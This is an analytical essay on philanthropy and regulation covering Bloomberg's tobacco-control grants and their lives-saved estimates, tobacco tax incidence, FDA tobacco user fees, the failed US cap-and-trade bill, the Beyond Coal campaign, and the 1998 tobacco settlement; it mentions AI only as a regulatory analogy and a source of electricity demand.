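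The Gates Foundation divides the work with Bloomberg by region and gave the Initiative $20 million in 2023. Its own grantees include a forum that helps African governments run their tax systems and a fund that gives those governments money and advice on tobacco policy. It also pays the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids to help countries defend their laws in court, as Uruguay had to do against Philip Morris.

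Countries have been better at drafting tobacco laws than at enforcing them. National experts rate compliance with each law from 0 to 10. Lyle and Hendrie found that countries whose laws reached the top score between 2016 and 2020 averaged just 3.9 for compliance with smoking bans and 3.4 for advertising bans. Some countries do much better. Bloomberg Philanthropies cites a 2022 study that found 80 to 85 percent compliance with the smoking ban in five Ukrainian cities. But its headline figure of 328 strong national policies, up from 60 in 2007, counts policies in place, which protect people only if they are obeyed.

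### How to count 35 million lives

Bloomberg Philanthropies doesn't explain how it reached its estimate of 35.2 million lives saved "to date". Lyle and Hendrie's published estimate for 2007 to 2020 is 28.3 million, and they set out their method in detail:

deaths averted = number of smokers × long-term fall in smoking × share of smokers whom smoking kills

The published result for India's pack warnings is 5.7 million deaths averted. Studies from rich countries suggest that going from weak warnings to the strongest ones cuts smoking by 4 percent. The model doubles this for poorer countries, on the assumption that smokers there know less about the risks, and doubles it again, to 16 percent, to cover 40 years of people quitting or never starting. It also assumes that smoking kills half of smokers in rich countries and 32.5 percent in poorer ones. The result for India therefore implies about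 110 million smokers (110 million × 0.16 × 0.325 ≈ 5.7 million).

So a fifth of the world total comes from one country's warning labels, and most of that fifth comes from two doublings. Lyle and Hendrie put a range of plus or minus 50 percent on their estimates, which they chose by convention and didn't derive from data.

Most of these deaths would have occurred in the future, so "saved to date" is misleading if Bloomberg's figure comes from a similar model. An earlier announcement on Bloomberg Philanthropies' website has the same problem. In *By the Numbers*, Ellis cited a study by Georgetown University and the foundation to claim that policies adopted between 2007 and 2010 had already saved more than 7 million lives. *The FCTC Turns 10* gives a similar figure for the same years, 7.5 million, but as deaths averted by 2050. The American results, in which 5.3 million fewer smokers meant 60,000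 fewer deaths after 17 years, offer a rough check. At that ratio, the 81 million fewer smokers in Lyle and Hendrie's estimate would mean about 900,000 deaths averted so far. Even that is probably too high, because the 81 million is a long-term figure.

The method also doesn't measure the funder's contribution. It counts any country that reaches the top score, whether or not that country ever received a grant. The total includes roughly a million deaths averted by stronger pack warnings in the United States, which isn't among the poorer countries the Initiative was set up to help. The FDA issued the rule requiring those warnings in 2020, but lawsuits from cigarette companies delayed it for years.

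Independent tests of the Initiative's effect are hard to find. The closest substitute is an evaluation of a similar British program, which spent £15 million helping 15 countries carry out the tobacco treaty. Siddiqi, Elsey and colleagues (2023), in *Framework Convention on Tobacco Control 2030*, surveyed the official responsible in 14 of them and scored the help received and the progress made. Countries that got more technical help made more progress, with a correlation of 0.61 for taxes and 0.91 for smoke-free laws, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the study had no comparison group, the officials were reporting on their own work, and the governments keenest to act may have asked for more help. Some of the interview evidence is more persuasive. A public health professional in Jordan said that the national tobacco committee had been inactive until the program began.

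*Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) compared cigarette consumption before and after governments adopted the treaty in 2003 and found no significant change in the rate at which consumption was already falling worldwide. Consumption fell faster than expected in rich countries and rose above the expected level in poorer ones. A falling world smoking rate is therefore poor evidence that the grants worked. Smoking bans and taxes may still work, since many governments signed the treaty and then did little.

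Vital Strategies says it contributed to 43 policy changes in 12 countries between 2018 and 2020. GiveWell didn't check that claim, but it found the group's case studies of tax increases and other policy changes in Ukraine, Chad and Indonesia believable.

The Initiative would be a good use of money even if it deserved only a small share of the credit. Dividing $1.6 billion by 28.3 million deaths gives $57 per death averted if the Initiative gets all the credit, and about $5,700 if it gets 1 percent. The second figure is in the same range as the cost per death averted at the best malaria charities. This comparison somewhat favors tobacco control, because malaria nets mostly save young children and the calculation ignores what governments spend on enforcement. If the true number of deaths averted is half the estimate, the Initiative would need 2 percent of the credit to reach the same $5,700.

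### Who pays a tobacco tax

Price elasticity measures how strongly sales respond to price. An elasticity of −0.5 means a 10 percent price rise cuts sales by 5 percent. Lyle and Hendrie cite an Austrian estimate of −0.7 for cigarettes smoked per person. Their model uses smaller values, −0.15 in rich countries and −0.20 in poorer ones, because it counts only people who quit, not those who cut down.

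In a hypothetical country, smokers buy 1 billion packs a year at $4 each, of which $2 is tax. The government adds another $1 of tax, and the price elasticity of demand is −0.5. If the companies pass on the whole increase, the price rises by 25 percent to $5 and sales fall by 12.5 percent to 875 million packs. Tax revenue rises from $2 billion to 875 million × $3, or about $2.63 billion. The result is different if the companies absorb some or all of the increase.

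| Pass-through | Price | Packs sold | Tax revenue | New tax paid by smokers | New tax paid by companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5.00 | 875 million | $2.63 billion | $875 million | $0 |
| 50% | $4.50 | 938 million | $2.81 billion | $469 million | $469 million |
| 0% | $4.00 | 1 billion | $3.00 billion | $0 | $1 billion |

In the bottom row, the industry pays the tax and smoking does not fall. In the top row, the companies pay none of the new tax, though they lose the profit on 125 million packs. Because the health gain comes entirely from the higher price, lower pass-through punishes cigarette companies more but prevents fewer deaths.

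This also explains a weakness in the WHO's tax target, which is set as a share of the price. Brazil, Morocco, Portugal and Thailand all reached the 75 percent target between 2016 and 2020, but their cigarettes had become cheaper after inflation, so Lyle and Hendrie credited the taxes with no deaths averted. Devex's *Low-income countries are missing out on tobacco tax gains amid aid cuts* counts only 40 countries that meet the target. Taxes therefore account for a small share of the lives saved in the MPOWER estimates mostly because few governments have raised them enough, so the estimates are weak evidence that warnings work better than taxes.

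### Making manufacturers fund their regulator

The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids spent much of the decade after 1998 lobbying for a federal law to let the FDA regulate tobacco. Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in 2009. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported it while its main rivals objected, so the campaigners didn't face a united industry. Open Philanthropy's reviewer also noted that the Johnson evaluation describes the Campaign as a key adviser on the law without showing how the Campaign changed anyone's vote.

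The act funds the FDA's tobacco work through a user fee, which the agency charges the companies it regulates. This fee is the closest tobacco precedent for making AI developers pay for their own oversight. The act sets the yearly total, which rose from $85 million in 2009 to $712 million in 2019 and stays at that level. The FDA first divides the total among six types of product, such as cigarettes, cigars and snuff, roughly in proportion to the federal excise tax on each. It then divides each type's share among manufacturers and importers by market share and bills them every quarter. If cigarettes' share were 85 percent, a company with 40 percent of the cigarette market would owe $712 million × 0.85 × 0.40, or about $242 million a year. A company that doesn't pay can't legally sell its products.

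The fixed total gives this design an advantage over a tobacco tax, because the regulator doesn't lose money when people stop smoking. If a company loses customers, part of its bill shifts to its rivals and the regulator's budget stays the same.

The fee is too small to affect smoking directly. It works out at less than 10 cents a pack, which companies can add to the price. Congress didn't link the total to inflation, so $712 million buys at least a fifth less than it did in 2019. The six product types also don't include e-cigarettes, which the FDA began regulating in 2016. The agency has since had to review applications for millions of vaping products with money from companies that sell cigarettes, cigars and other older products. It asked Congress for years to extend the fee to e-cigarettes.

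A regulator with a guaranteed budget can still be weak. In April 2025 the Trump administration removed the director of the FDA's tobacco center and dismissed many of its staff, even though their salaries came from industry fees rather than taxes.

### Objections to the taxes and to the donors

Tobacco taxes are regressive, meaning they take a larger share of income from poor people than from rich ones. A pack-a-day smoker facing the extra $1 pays $365 more a year, which is 3.65 percent of a $10,000 income and less than 0.4 percent of a $100,000 one. The usual reply is that poorer smokers are more likely to quit when the price goes up, as Chaloupka and colleagues found, so they get more of the health benefit. Poor smokers who are too addicted to quit miss that benefit and have less to spend on food, though a government could offset this by spending the revenue on health care or cash benefits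 for the poor.

Higher taxes can also encourage smuggling. *Bloomberg's Influence on WHO, Vital Strategies Blocks Tobacco Harm Reduction*, a fiercely critical article in The Tribune, claims that Bloomberg-funded advocates pushed for a 154 percent tax increase in Pakistan in 2023, and that illicit trade then grew by 44 percent while smoking rates barely changed. The seriousness of that growth depends on how large the illicit trade already was. If it was a quarter of the market, a 44 percent increase would replace about 15 percent of legal sales, which is serious but wouldn't cancel out a large price rise. The *Health Taxes to Save Lives Report*, from a task force led by Michael Bloomberg and the former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers, says that most such criticism does not stand up to analysis and that none of it justifies inaction. Since Bloomberg also funds the campaigns, that conclusion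 needs support from researchers he doesn't fund.

The complaint about foreign influence is stronger than campaigners tend to admit. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *International Tobacco Control Grants* explains that its staff negotiate the project plan and budget with each grantee, sometimes in a two-day visit, and that it can end a grant at any time. A local group that depends on such a grant has good reason to share the funder's priorities. However, 182 parties have ratified the tobacco treaty, so in most countries the grantees are asking a government to do what it has already promised. The cigarette companies lobbying against them are often foreign too, and much richer. But a poor country's health ministry has limited time, and a donor who pays for staff inside it will affect what it works on. *The FCTC Turns 10* suggests that governments should eventually pay for their own programs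 by setting aside part of the tobacco tax, which would answer most of the complaint.

The dispute about vaping is partly about evidence and partly about whom to protect. The Tribune article credits heated tobacco with a 40 percent fall in cigarette sales in Japan and accuses Bloomberg's grantees of denying smokers a safer substitute. Bloomberg's American grants target teenage vaping, and the Gates Foundation notes that in countries with data, young people are nine times as likely as adults to use the newer products. Both sides could be right, because a ban on flavors may keep some teenagers away from nicotine and some adults on cigarettes. A tax based on harm would be heavy on cigarettes and much lighter on vapes, which would give smokers a reason to switch. A ban on flavored vapes weakens that reason, so its supporters have to show that it prevents more harm to teenagers than it causes to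 adults who would otherwise have stopped smoking.

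## Campaigns against coal plants and for carbon limits

A carbon price works much like a tobacco tax, and customers pay a good part of it. In the late 2000s the largest American climate funders backed a national carbon price, but Congress never passed one. In 2011 Michael Bloomberg began funding a narrower campaign to close American coal plants one at a time. Hundreds have closed since, though many would have closed anyway.

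### The plan for a national carbon price

Six foundations, including Hewlett and Packard, sponsored *Design to Win* (2007), a plan for climate philanthropy by the consulting firm California Environmental Associates. *Design to Win* aimed to cut yearly emissions by 30 billion tonnes by 2030, about half of the world emissions it projected for that year. Its main policy was a legal cap on carbon with tradable permits. It estimated existing climate giving at about $200 million a year and asked for another $600 million.

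The consultants also worried about lock-in. A new coal plant runs for more than 50 years, so donors who help to block one prevent decades of emissions. Closing old plants early seemed much less promising, because the consultants expected it to account for only 0.1 billion of the roughly 11 billion tonnes of emissions they thought donors could help to cut.

In 2008 three foundations set up the ClimateWorks Foundation to carry out the plan. Hewlett committed $500 million, the largest grant in its history, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics To Reduce Carbon Emissions*. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Can Philanthropy Curb Climate Change?* (2022), ClimateWorks spent $42 million on consultants to work out the details and $50 million on advice to governments at the 2009 United Nations climate meeting, which ended without an agreement. It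 never raised the extra $600 million a year. In a later published review of its failures, ClimateWorks found that its founders had assumed governments wanted to fix the problem and only needed help with the policies.

The American bill would have created a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and issues a permit for each tonne, and companies trade the permits. If a permit cost $15, a coal plant that emits one tonne per megawatt-hour of electricity would pay $15 more for each megawatt-hour, while a gas plant that emits half as much would pay $7.50 more. Coal plants would therefore lose customers to gas, and both would lose customers to wind.

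Bartosiewicz and Miley describe a coalition of national environmental groups backed by rich funders. Guber (2020) reports in *High Hopes and Bitter Disappointment* that its allies included Ford, BP and the United Auto Workers, and that by some estimates it spent nearly $100 million. The House of Representatives passed a bill to limit carbon emissions in June 2009, but Senate leaders gave up on theirs in July 2010 without a vote.

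### Why the bill failed

The Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol, in *Naming the Problem* (2013), blamed the strategy for the failure of cap and trade. The US Climate Action Partnership, an alliance of environmental groups and large companies, concentrated on making deals in Congress and did little to rouse voters. It needed Republican votes because Democrats from coal and oil states reliably vote against carbon limits, and it counted on the companies to deliver them, according to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013). But business no longer had that much influence over the Republican Party. A reply to Skocpol, Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight*, agrees about the party but points out that hardly anyone saw this coming in 2006.

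Skocpol contrasted the climate campaign with the one for health insurance reform, which built a grassroots movement and won in the same Congress. This is only one comparison, and not a very close one, because health reform passed with no Republican votes, which a climate bill could hardly have done while coal-state Democrats opposed it. The Rockefeller Family Fund, whose director favors movement-building, commissioned Skocpol's report, according to Global Dashboard's *Where it all went wrong on US climate policy*.

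Matthew Nisbet of American University argued in *Climate Shift* (2011) that lack of money wasn't the problem. He found that 45 environmental groups spent $394 million on climate and energy policy in 2009, according to *In cap and trade fight, environmentalists had spending edge over opponents* (2011). Wichita Liberty's *Study looks at spending, strategy in cap and trade debate* puts his figure for opponents at $259 million.

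The Center for Progressive Reform objected that Nisbet's comparison counted the lobbying budgets of companies such as BP on the environmentalists' side, though BP may have spent its budget on other things. Grist's *Opponents of climate bill far outspent environmentalists* (2011) used Nisbet's own data to put opponents ahead by almost five to one in advertising, a ratio that includes general image advertising by three oil companies. Nisbet replied in Pacific Standard's *Placing the Blame for Death of Cap-and-Trade* that he had measured each side's resources, not its spending on the bill. He asked why environmentalists would depend on the companies again if they really had contributed nothing after three years of courtship. That is a good question, but it supports Skocpol's argument more than his own.

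The spending figures don't show which side had more money behind it on this bill, but they make it unlikely that the campaign failed for lack of another $50 million. Winning might also have achieved little. The climate activist Bill McKibben argued in Grist's *Beyond baby steps* that after so much delay, a small carbon price would no longer be enough.

### How Beyond Coal put pressure on plant owners

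The Sierra Club started by fighting new coal plants. In the early 2000s a White House task force called for 200 of them, and the club's lawyers and volunteers helped stop almost all of them, according to Grunwald's *Can the war on coal still be won?*. The 2008 financial crisis also helped, because utilities began to expect less demand for electricity. The club then turned to existing plants, and Bloomberg gave it $50 million to launch Beyond Coal as a formal campaign.

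In many states, a public utility commission decides which costs an electric utility can charge to its customers. When the federal government tightens limits on soot or mercury, the owner of an old coal plant has to install new equipment or shut the plant down. The owner may prefer the equipment, even if it is expensive, because utilities usually earn a return on what they invest. To pay for it, the owner asks the commission for permission to raise rates. Beyond Coal's lawyers then bring in experts to argue that customers would pay less if the plant closed.

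Mary Anne Hitt, then the campaign's director, said in *How much credit can Beyond Coal claim for plant closures?* (Storrow, 2019) that usually only utilities, consumer advocates and big industrial customers came to these hearings before the campaign. The campaign also challenged permits and filed lawsuits.

A 2015 hearing in Oklahoma shows the method at its best. Oklahoma Gas & Electric wanted the largest rate increase in the state's history to upgrade a coal plant. The Sierra Club's lawyer, Kristin Henry, got an executive to admit that the company's forecast assumed no new coal regulations for 30 years, although the government was finalizing four that year. She asked nothing about climate or health. Walmart, the state's hospitals and a group of industrial customers that included a Koch Industries factory made similar arguments because they wanted cheaper power.

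So the damage from coal smoke came into these cases only indirectly, through the cost of obeying pollution rules. The method also works only where a public body must approve a company's spending and will listen to outsiders. A frontier developer needs no such approval to train a model.

### Big Sandy, from filing to surcharge

In mid-2011 American Electric Power planned to retire an 800-megawatt coal unit at its Big Sandy plant in Kentucky, according to the trade magazine Coal Age. Late that year its subsidiary Kentucky Power reversed course and asked the state commission to approve about $940 million in pollution controls. The controls would have raised rates by about 30 percent.

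The Sierra Club hired the consulting firm Synapse Energy Economics to testify on Kentucky Power's request to retrofit Big Sandy 2, a coal unit, with environmental controls. Synapse calculated that retiring the unit and getting the power elsewhere would be cheaper, as its *Kentucky Power Application for Environmental Control Retrofit of Big Sandy 2* describes. Kentucky Power withdrew the request on May 30, 2012, when the commission was about to rule, and the unit closed in 2015.

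Kentucky Power had planned the closure a year earlier, so the idea didn't come from the campaign. The campaign may have kept the company from reversing that plan, which could matter a great deal because a company that has just spent $940 million upgrading a plant wants to run it for a long time. But Kentucky Power might have dropped the upgrade anyway once it found a cheaper option.

For the cheaper option, Kentucky Power bought half of the coal-fired Mitchell plant in West Virginia from a sister company for about $530 million, with a rate increase of about 8 percent, according to Coal Age. Utility Dive put the cost to the average customer at about $6 a month. Customers avoided the larger increase, but the effect on carbon emissions is unclear, because Mitchell was already running and other plants had to supply the customers who had been using that half of its power.

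Customers have also been paying for the closure since June 2025, through a surcharge on their bills that repays bonds covering Big Sandy's retirement costs, storm damage and other expenses, according to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Securitization Charges to appear on bills beginning June 30, 2025* (2025). The commission expects the bonds to save customers $90 million over 20 years compared with other ways of charging them. But according to the Mountain Association, a Kentucky nonprofit, the commission has acknowledged concerns that such bonds shift all the risk from the utility to its customers.

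Shareholders in coal mining companies lost more. By the end of 2015, three of the four largest American coal mining companies had filed for bankruptcy (Houser, Bordoff and Marsters, 2017, *Can Coal Make a Comeback?*), and many miners lost their jobs. None of these losses funded payments to people made ill by coal smoke.

### How much of the decline the campaign caused

When Beyond Coal launched in 2011, the United States had 530 coal plants. By June 2019, 289 had closed. The Sierra Club's *Beyond Coal* now lists 390 as retired or due to retire and 140 as active. Bloomberg had given the campaign more than $174 million by 2021. In 2019 he announced $500 million for Beyond Carbon, which aims to close the remaining coal plants by 2030, stop new gas plants and elect politicians who support climate action.

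Energy analysts tend to give cheap gas most of the credit for coal plant closures. Hans Daniels of Doyle Trading Consultants told Storrow that the campaign's effect "paled compared to cold, hard economics". Leah Stokes, who studies climate policy, replied that prices alone can't close plants in states where regulators protect coal, so somebody has to argue for closing them.

Drake and York (2021) tried to separate the causes in *Kicking Ash*, a study of American coal units from 2008 to 2016 (a plant can have several units). In that time, 348 units retired or switched to gas. Their statistical model estimates how much each factor lengthens or shortens a unit's working life. They summarized the results in *What's really driving coal power's demise*, published in The Conversation.

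| Factor | Average cut in the life of an affected unit |
|---|---|
| Beyond Coal campaign | 24.4 months |
| Cross-State Air Pollution Rule | about 21 months |
| High average use of renewable plants nearby | 15 months |
| Low gas prices | no significant effect |

The federal air pollution rule did more in total because it affected more units, cutting their combined lives by 1,170 years. Drake and York's finding on gas is surprising. One possible explanation is that gas prices fell nationwide at about the same time, which makes their effect hard to detect by comparing units. In the model, steadier gas prices did speed up retirements.

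Even the estimate of the campaign's effect may be too high, because Beyond Coal targeted the least efficient plants, which were likely to close early anyway. Drake and York adjusted for other causes of closure, but the campaigners may have noticed weaknesses that are missing from the data. A fair range for the average effect is therefore from almost nothing to two years' earlier closure per targeted unit. No study covers the closures since 2016.

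Two years is a small part of a coal plant's 50- or 60-year life, and much less than the campaign's publicity implies. The Sierra Club says that coal retirements have prevented 60,000 premature deaths, but if a plant would have closed two years later without the campaign, the campaign brought only two years of cleaner air.

The campaign was probably still a bargain. Suppose a typical target emitted 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and closed 24.4 months early, avoiding about 4.1 million tonnes at that site. Drake and York estimate that other coal units picked up 40 percent of the lost output, which leaves about 2.4 million. If gas plants that emit half as much supplied the rest, the net saving is about 1.2 million tonnes. Suppose also that Bloomberg's $174 million brought about 100 such closures, far fewer than the 190 Grunwald credited the campaign with helping to achieve by 2015.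 Each tonne avoided then cost about $1.40. If the true effect was a tenth as large, the cost was $14, still well below most estimates of the damage a tonne does.

Drake and York also estimate that the retirements they studied cut emissions by 104 to 178 million tonnes a year. By that estimate, American closures up to 2016 cut emissions by at least as much as *Design to Win* had expected from early retirement worldwide by 2030.

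### Which gains lasted

The closed plants have mostly stayed closed. Coal now supplies about one seventh of American electricity, down from half in 2010, and the country's newest coal plant opened more than a decade ago. Emissions from electricity generation are about 40 percent below their 2005 level. Grunwald reports that the Trump administration held the largest federal coal auction in over ten years and received a single bid of less than a cent per ton.

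Legal and regulatory victories have been easier to undo. The Oklahoma commission rejected the coal upgrade in 2015, then reversed itself under political pressure. Henry won in the state's supreme court in 2018, but by then the company had gone ahead with the upgrade, and the commission eventually let it charge customers for the work. In Ohio, the utility FirstEnergy bribed legislators to make customers subsidize two old coal plants, and the subsidies continued for years after the bribery became public.

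Federal rules have proved just as fragile. On September 14, 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency repealed most of the 2024 limits on carbon from power plants and proposed repealing the rest. EPA (2026) estimates savings of up to $310 billion and argues that the limits relied on carbon capture technology that isn't ready at the necessary scale. It also says the limits would have forced many plants to retire early, so the repeal mainly prevents future closures. Twenty-one states sued to restore the limits (Sorg, 2026, *21 States Sue EPA to Reinstate Climate Pollution Rules for Power Plants*).

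A plan to close a coal plant can also fail. Consumers Energy intended to shut its J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan in 2025, and state regulators had agreed that the replacements would be cheaper and cleaner. Shortly before the closure, the Department of Energy used an emergency power to order the plant to stay open. In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) that the order was unlawful, because the power covers only shortages that call for immediate federal action. Two months later, the department issued its seventh order for the plant (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). It has also kept coal plants open in Indiana and Florida.

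Consumers Energy has spent more than $300 million to keep Campbell running and wants customers to repay it. Customers in Wisconsin alone faced an estimated $117 million, according to Kiefer's (2026) *Court ruling spares Wisconsin ratepayers costs of keeping Michigan coal plant open*. The Sierra Club, which joined the lawsuit, estimates that all the department's orders together cost about $550 million a year. At that rate, the orders cost customers as much in four months as Bloomberg had given Beyond Coal in ten years. The orders may have some benefit, since Howland (2026), in *DOE emergency orders are incurring additional costs. What are the benefits?*, found that some of the units ran when electricity was scarce.

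Electricity demand is also rising again, partly because of AI. Utilities have proposed about 200 new gas plants to supply data centers, and some are reconsidering plans to replace coal with renewables. In Kentucky, regulators decided to let the Mitchell plant keep running after 2028 at customers' expense and criticized Kentucky Power for deciding to retire part of Big Sandy, according to WEKU's *Kentucky Power customers will pay to keep Mitchell coal plant running* (2026). Beyond Coal can still win some of these cases. In Minnesota, it helped persuade Xcel Energy to delay all but one of its planned gas plants and build more wind, solar and storage. But Grunwald thinks the campaign is now unlikely to end American coal power by 2030.

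### Experts or protesters

After the cap-and-trade defeat, some donors concluded that climate philanthropy relied too much on policy experts. Lee Wasserman, director of the Rockefeller Family Fund, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that big changes in America almost never happen without a fight and that funders are "lovers, not fighters". In 2020 two Rockefeller heirs started the Equation Campaign with $30 million of their own money. It funds protests, lawsuits and legal defense against new oil and gas projects, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Rockefeller Heirs Launch Campaign to Block Oil and Gas Development* (2021). Co-founder Rebecca Lambert compared cutting demand without cutting supply to using half a pair of scissors.

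The dispute is also about who gets the money. Jeff Bezos's Earth Fund first planned to give five large environmental groups $100 million each and a few environmental justice groups $2 million each. After complaints, it gave $43 million each to two funds that support environmental justice groups.

ClimateWorks has had to defend a poor record, since global emissions kept rising through most of its existence. Its former interim chief, Chris DeCardy, points out that projected warming fell from 4°C to about 3°C in the decade to 2022, and credits philanthropy with helping solar power, wind power and electric cars to spread. But falling technology costs and government subsidies explain much of that improvement, and grants only part of it. The evidence for protests is no stronger. Lambert notes that the industry has called local opposition the biggest obstacle to new pipelines, which suggests that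 protests delay projects but doesn't show that they reduce the world's oil use.

Beyond Coal doesn't fit neatly on either side. It used local volunteers against new plants and expert witnesses against old ones, and it could offer a replacement, whether gas, wind or another coal plant. Pipeline opponents often have no substitute to offer the people who buy the oil, and other producers may replace much of the supply that opponents block, as with Chevron's oil.

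## Lawsuits that made tobacco companies pay

Lawsuits appealed to American opponents of smoking in the 1990s largely because they could make companies pay without a vote in any legislature. By the end of 1998, the largest cigarette makers had promised the states about $246 billion over 25 years, a record for American civil litigation. Foundations financed little of the litigation, and smokers ended up paying nearly all of the money.

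### Why smokers lost and states did better

For 40 years the companies argued both that nobody had proved cigarettes dangerous and that smokers had known the danger and accepted it, according to ABA Journal's *Up in Smoke*. The two claims were hard to reconcile, but they worked. Cost was another obstacle to suing. Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey smoker, sued in 1983 and died the next year. A jury awarded her husband $400,000, but an appeals court threw out the award, and the family gave up in 1992 when their lawyers decided they couldn't afford a second trial. Earlier that year, the Supreme Court had ruled in her case that the federal law on pack warnings blocked claims that cigarette advertising after 1969 should have warned smokers better. When federal law displaces state law in this way, it is called preemption.

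In 1993 Michael Lewis, a Mississippi lawyer, suggested a different plaintiff, the state itself, to Mike Moore, its attorney general, the chief legal officer who can sue companies on the public's behalf. Mississippi helped pay for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for poor people, so it was paying to treat many sick smokers. Moore sued in May 1994 to get that money back. "The state of Mississippi didn't smoke cigarettes," he said, as Weinstein and Nelson reported in *Untested Theory Becoming Tobacco Firms' Top Threat* (1996).

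The change of plaintiff also simplified the case. The companies wanted to question perhaps thousands of Medicaid patients to cast doubt on what had made each one ill. Moore replied that the state was like a taxpayer recovering the cost of cleaning up a company's chemical waste, and judges in Mississippi and Minnesota let the companies question only 20 patients. By the end of 1997, 41 states had sued.

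The industry's most awkward reply was that smokers save governments money by dying early. *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation* (Viscusi and Hersch, 2009) estimated that in 1995 smoking added 58 cents a pack in medical costs but saved $1.26 a pack in pensions. After other costs and savings were included, each pack saved public and private insurance funds a net 32 cents. Mississippi told the court that claiming credit for these savings was like robbing smokers' graves.

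The industry had a point about the accounting. Viscusi and Hersch add that the states blamed every smoking-related Medicaid bill on the companies' misconduct, as if nobody would have smoked without it. But counting a premature death as a saving is a poor way to measure harm. No court resolved the argument, because every state case ended before a verdict.

### Who financed the cases

Moore couldn't afford a long fight with the tobacco industry, so he hired private lawyers on contingency, according to EBSCO. Lawyers on contingency earn a share of the recovery if the client wins or settles, and nothing otherwise. The lawyers in the state cases paid the costs up front, typically in return for 25 percent of the recovery. Richard Scruggs, a law school friend of Moore's who had made a fortune from asbestos cases, estimated in 1996 that he had spent more than $2 million. He flew Moore around the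 country in his own jet to recruit other states. In Minnesota, Massachusetts and Connecticut, health insurers shared the costs.

Lawyers could have good reason to risk their money on a state's case but not on a smoker's. Suppose a claim has a 5 percent chance of success and the lawyers' fee is 25 percent of any award. A $3 billion state claim would then be worth an average of $37.5 million to the lawyers, enough to justify spending $2 million on it. A smoker's $1 million claim would be worth $12,500, and the tobacco companies could make any case cost far more than that.

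Arbitrators awarded $3.4 billion in fees to 11 firms that represented Florida, $3.3 billion to six that represented Texas and $1.4 billion to 13 that represented Mississippi, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Suit Lawyers to Get Record $8.1 Billion*. Fees for all states totaled more than $15 billion, and Scruggs's own share was about $1 billion. The lawyers said they had taken large risks, which was true for those who represented the first few states but much less so for those whose states joined late. Some Republican senators wanted to cap the fees at $250 an hour, a rate at which $15 billion would pay for 60 million hours of work.

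The companies pay these fees on top of what they pay the states. The 1998 settlement caps the fees at $500 million a year, so paying them may take up to 25 years, the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported.

### How much credit foundations can claim

Some foundation money did go toward calculating damages. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation gave the health economist Dorothy Rice a grant to estimate what smoking cost each state. The Online Archive of California's *Guide to the Dorothy P. Rice Papers* lists her reports to the foundation alongside depositions and motions from a state's tobacco suit, apparently Mississippi's. But the reports date from 1995, the year after Mississippi sued, so they didn't start the litigation, though good cost estimates probably helped the states negotiate.

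Public opinion also moved toward the states. A third of Texans supported their state's suit in April 1996, and nearly three quarters did a year later, according to a Dallas Morning News poll. Foundations were paying for campaigns against smoking at the time, but whistleblowers were also appearing on national television and the companies' secret documents were coming out. The leaks seem more likely to explain such a fast change.

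Philanthropy played its clearest role in the negotiations. Matthew Myers, a leader of the Johnson-funded Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, joined secret talks with the industry in 1997 as an adviser to the attorneys general. A memo from the White House Domestic Policy Council described his organization as "intimately involved".

The talks produced a national deal in June 1997, which needed approval from Congress. Myers's group praised it. According to Bloch, Daynard and Roemer (1998), the opposition formed around the American Lung Association and more than 350 mostly local groups, which objected to giving the industry any protection from lawsuits. That coalition had "a bare-bones budget". Donors therefore can't claim much credit for the resistance to a weak settlement, since the best-funded group in the field backed the deal.

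Congress turned the deal into a much tougher bill, sponsored by Senator John McCain. The companies advertised heavily against it, and it failed in the Senate in June 1998. Four states that were close to trial while Congress debated settled separately for about $40 billion. The other 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement that November.

| | National deal of June 1997 | State settlements of 1997 and 1998 |
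|---|---|---|
| Payments over 25 years | $368.5 billion | $246 billion |
| Average charge per pack | 62 cents | about 40 cents |
| FDA regulation of tobacco | Yes, but no ban on nicotine for 10 years | No |
| Fines if teenage smoking stayed high | Yes | No |
| Protection for the companies | Yearly cap on damages from private suits | States gave up their claims, but smokers could still sue |

The figure of 62 cents comes from the Congressional Research Service, and the bill would have charged at least $1.10.

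In hindsight, the opponents probably lost more than they gained. FDA regulation took another 11 years, and Myers says some of his colleagues wrongly believed that the states' cases would go to trial if the deal failed. The opponents did preserve the right to sue, which proved useful. In 2000, a Florida jury awarded $145 billion in punitive damages to a class of sick smokers. The state's supreme court threw out the award and broke up the class, but let its members sue individually without having to prove again that cigarettes cause disease or that the companies had hidden it. By the end of 2013, smokers or their families had won 71 of 105 such trials, according to the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services' *History of Tobacco Product Litigation*. In Louisiana, another class action made the companies pay more than $240 million for services to help smokers quit.

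### What the companies agreed to pay

The Master Settlement Agreement promised 46 states about $206 billion over its first 25 years. Cutler, Gruber and colleagues (2000), in *The Economic Impacts of the Tobacco Settlement*, calculated that the main yearly payments through 2025 were worth $87 billion at the time, because money due decades later is worth less than money now. The payments have no end date. Leaving aside some smaller adjustments, the yearly amount is:

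payment = base amount × inflation since the settlement × (1 − 0.98 × fall in sales since 1997)

The base amount rose from $4.5 billion in 2000 to $9 billion in 2018, and the inflation adjustment is at least 3 percent a year. If the base is $8 billion, the inflation adjustment has been 3 percent a year for ten years, and sales are down 40 percent, the companies owe $8 billion × 1.34 × 0.608, or about $6.5 billion. Because the payment falls almost in step with sales, it amounts to a roughly fixed charge on each pack, adjusted for inflation. Economists therefore tend to treat it as a cigarette tax.

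A company that hadn't signed the 1998 agreement, or didn't exist yet, could have undercut those that signed. To prevent this, the agreement gave states a strong financial reason to pass laws requiring such companies to put a similar amount per pack into escrow for 25 years. Viscusi and Hersch point out that even a new company with a completely safe cigarette would have to pay. These laws stop cheap brands from undoing the price rise, but they also make it harder for new companies to compete with the ones that misled the public.

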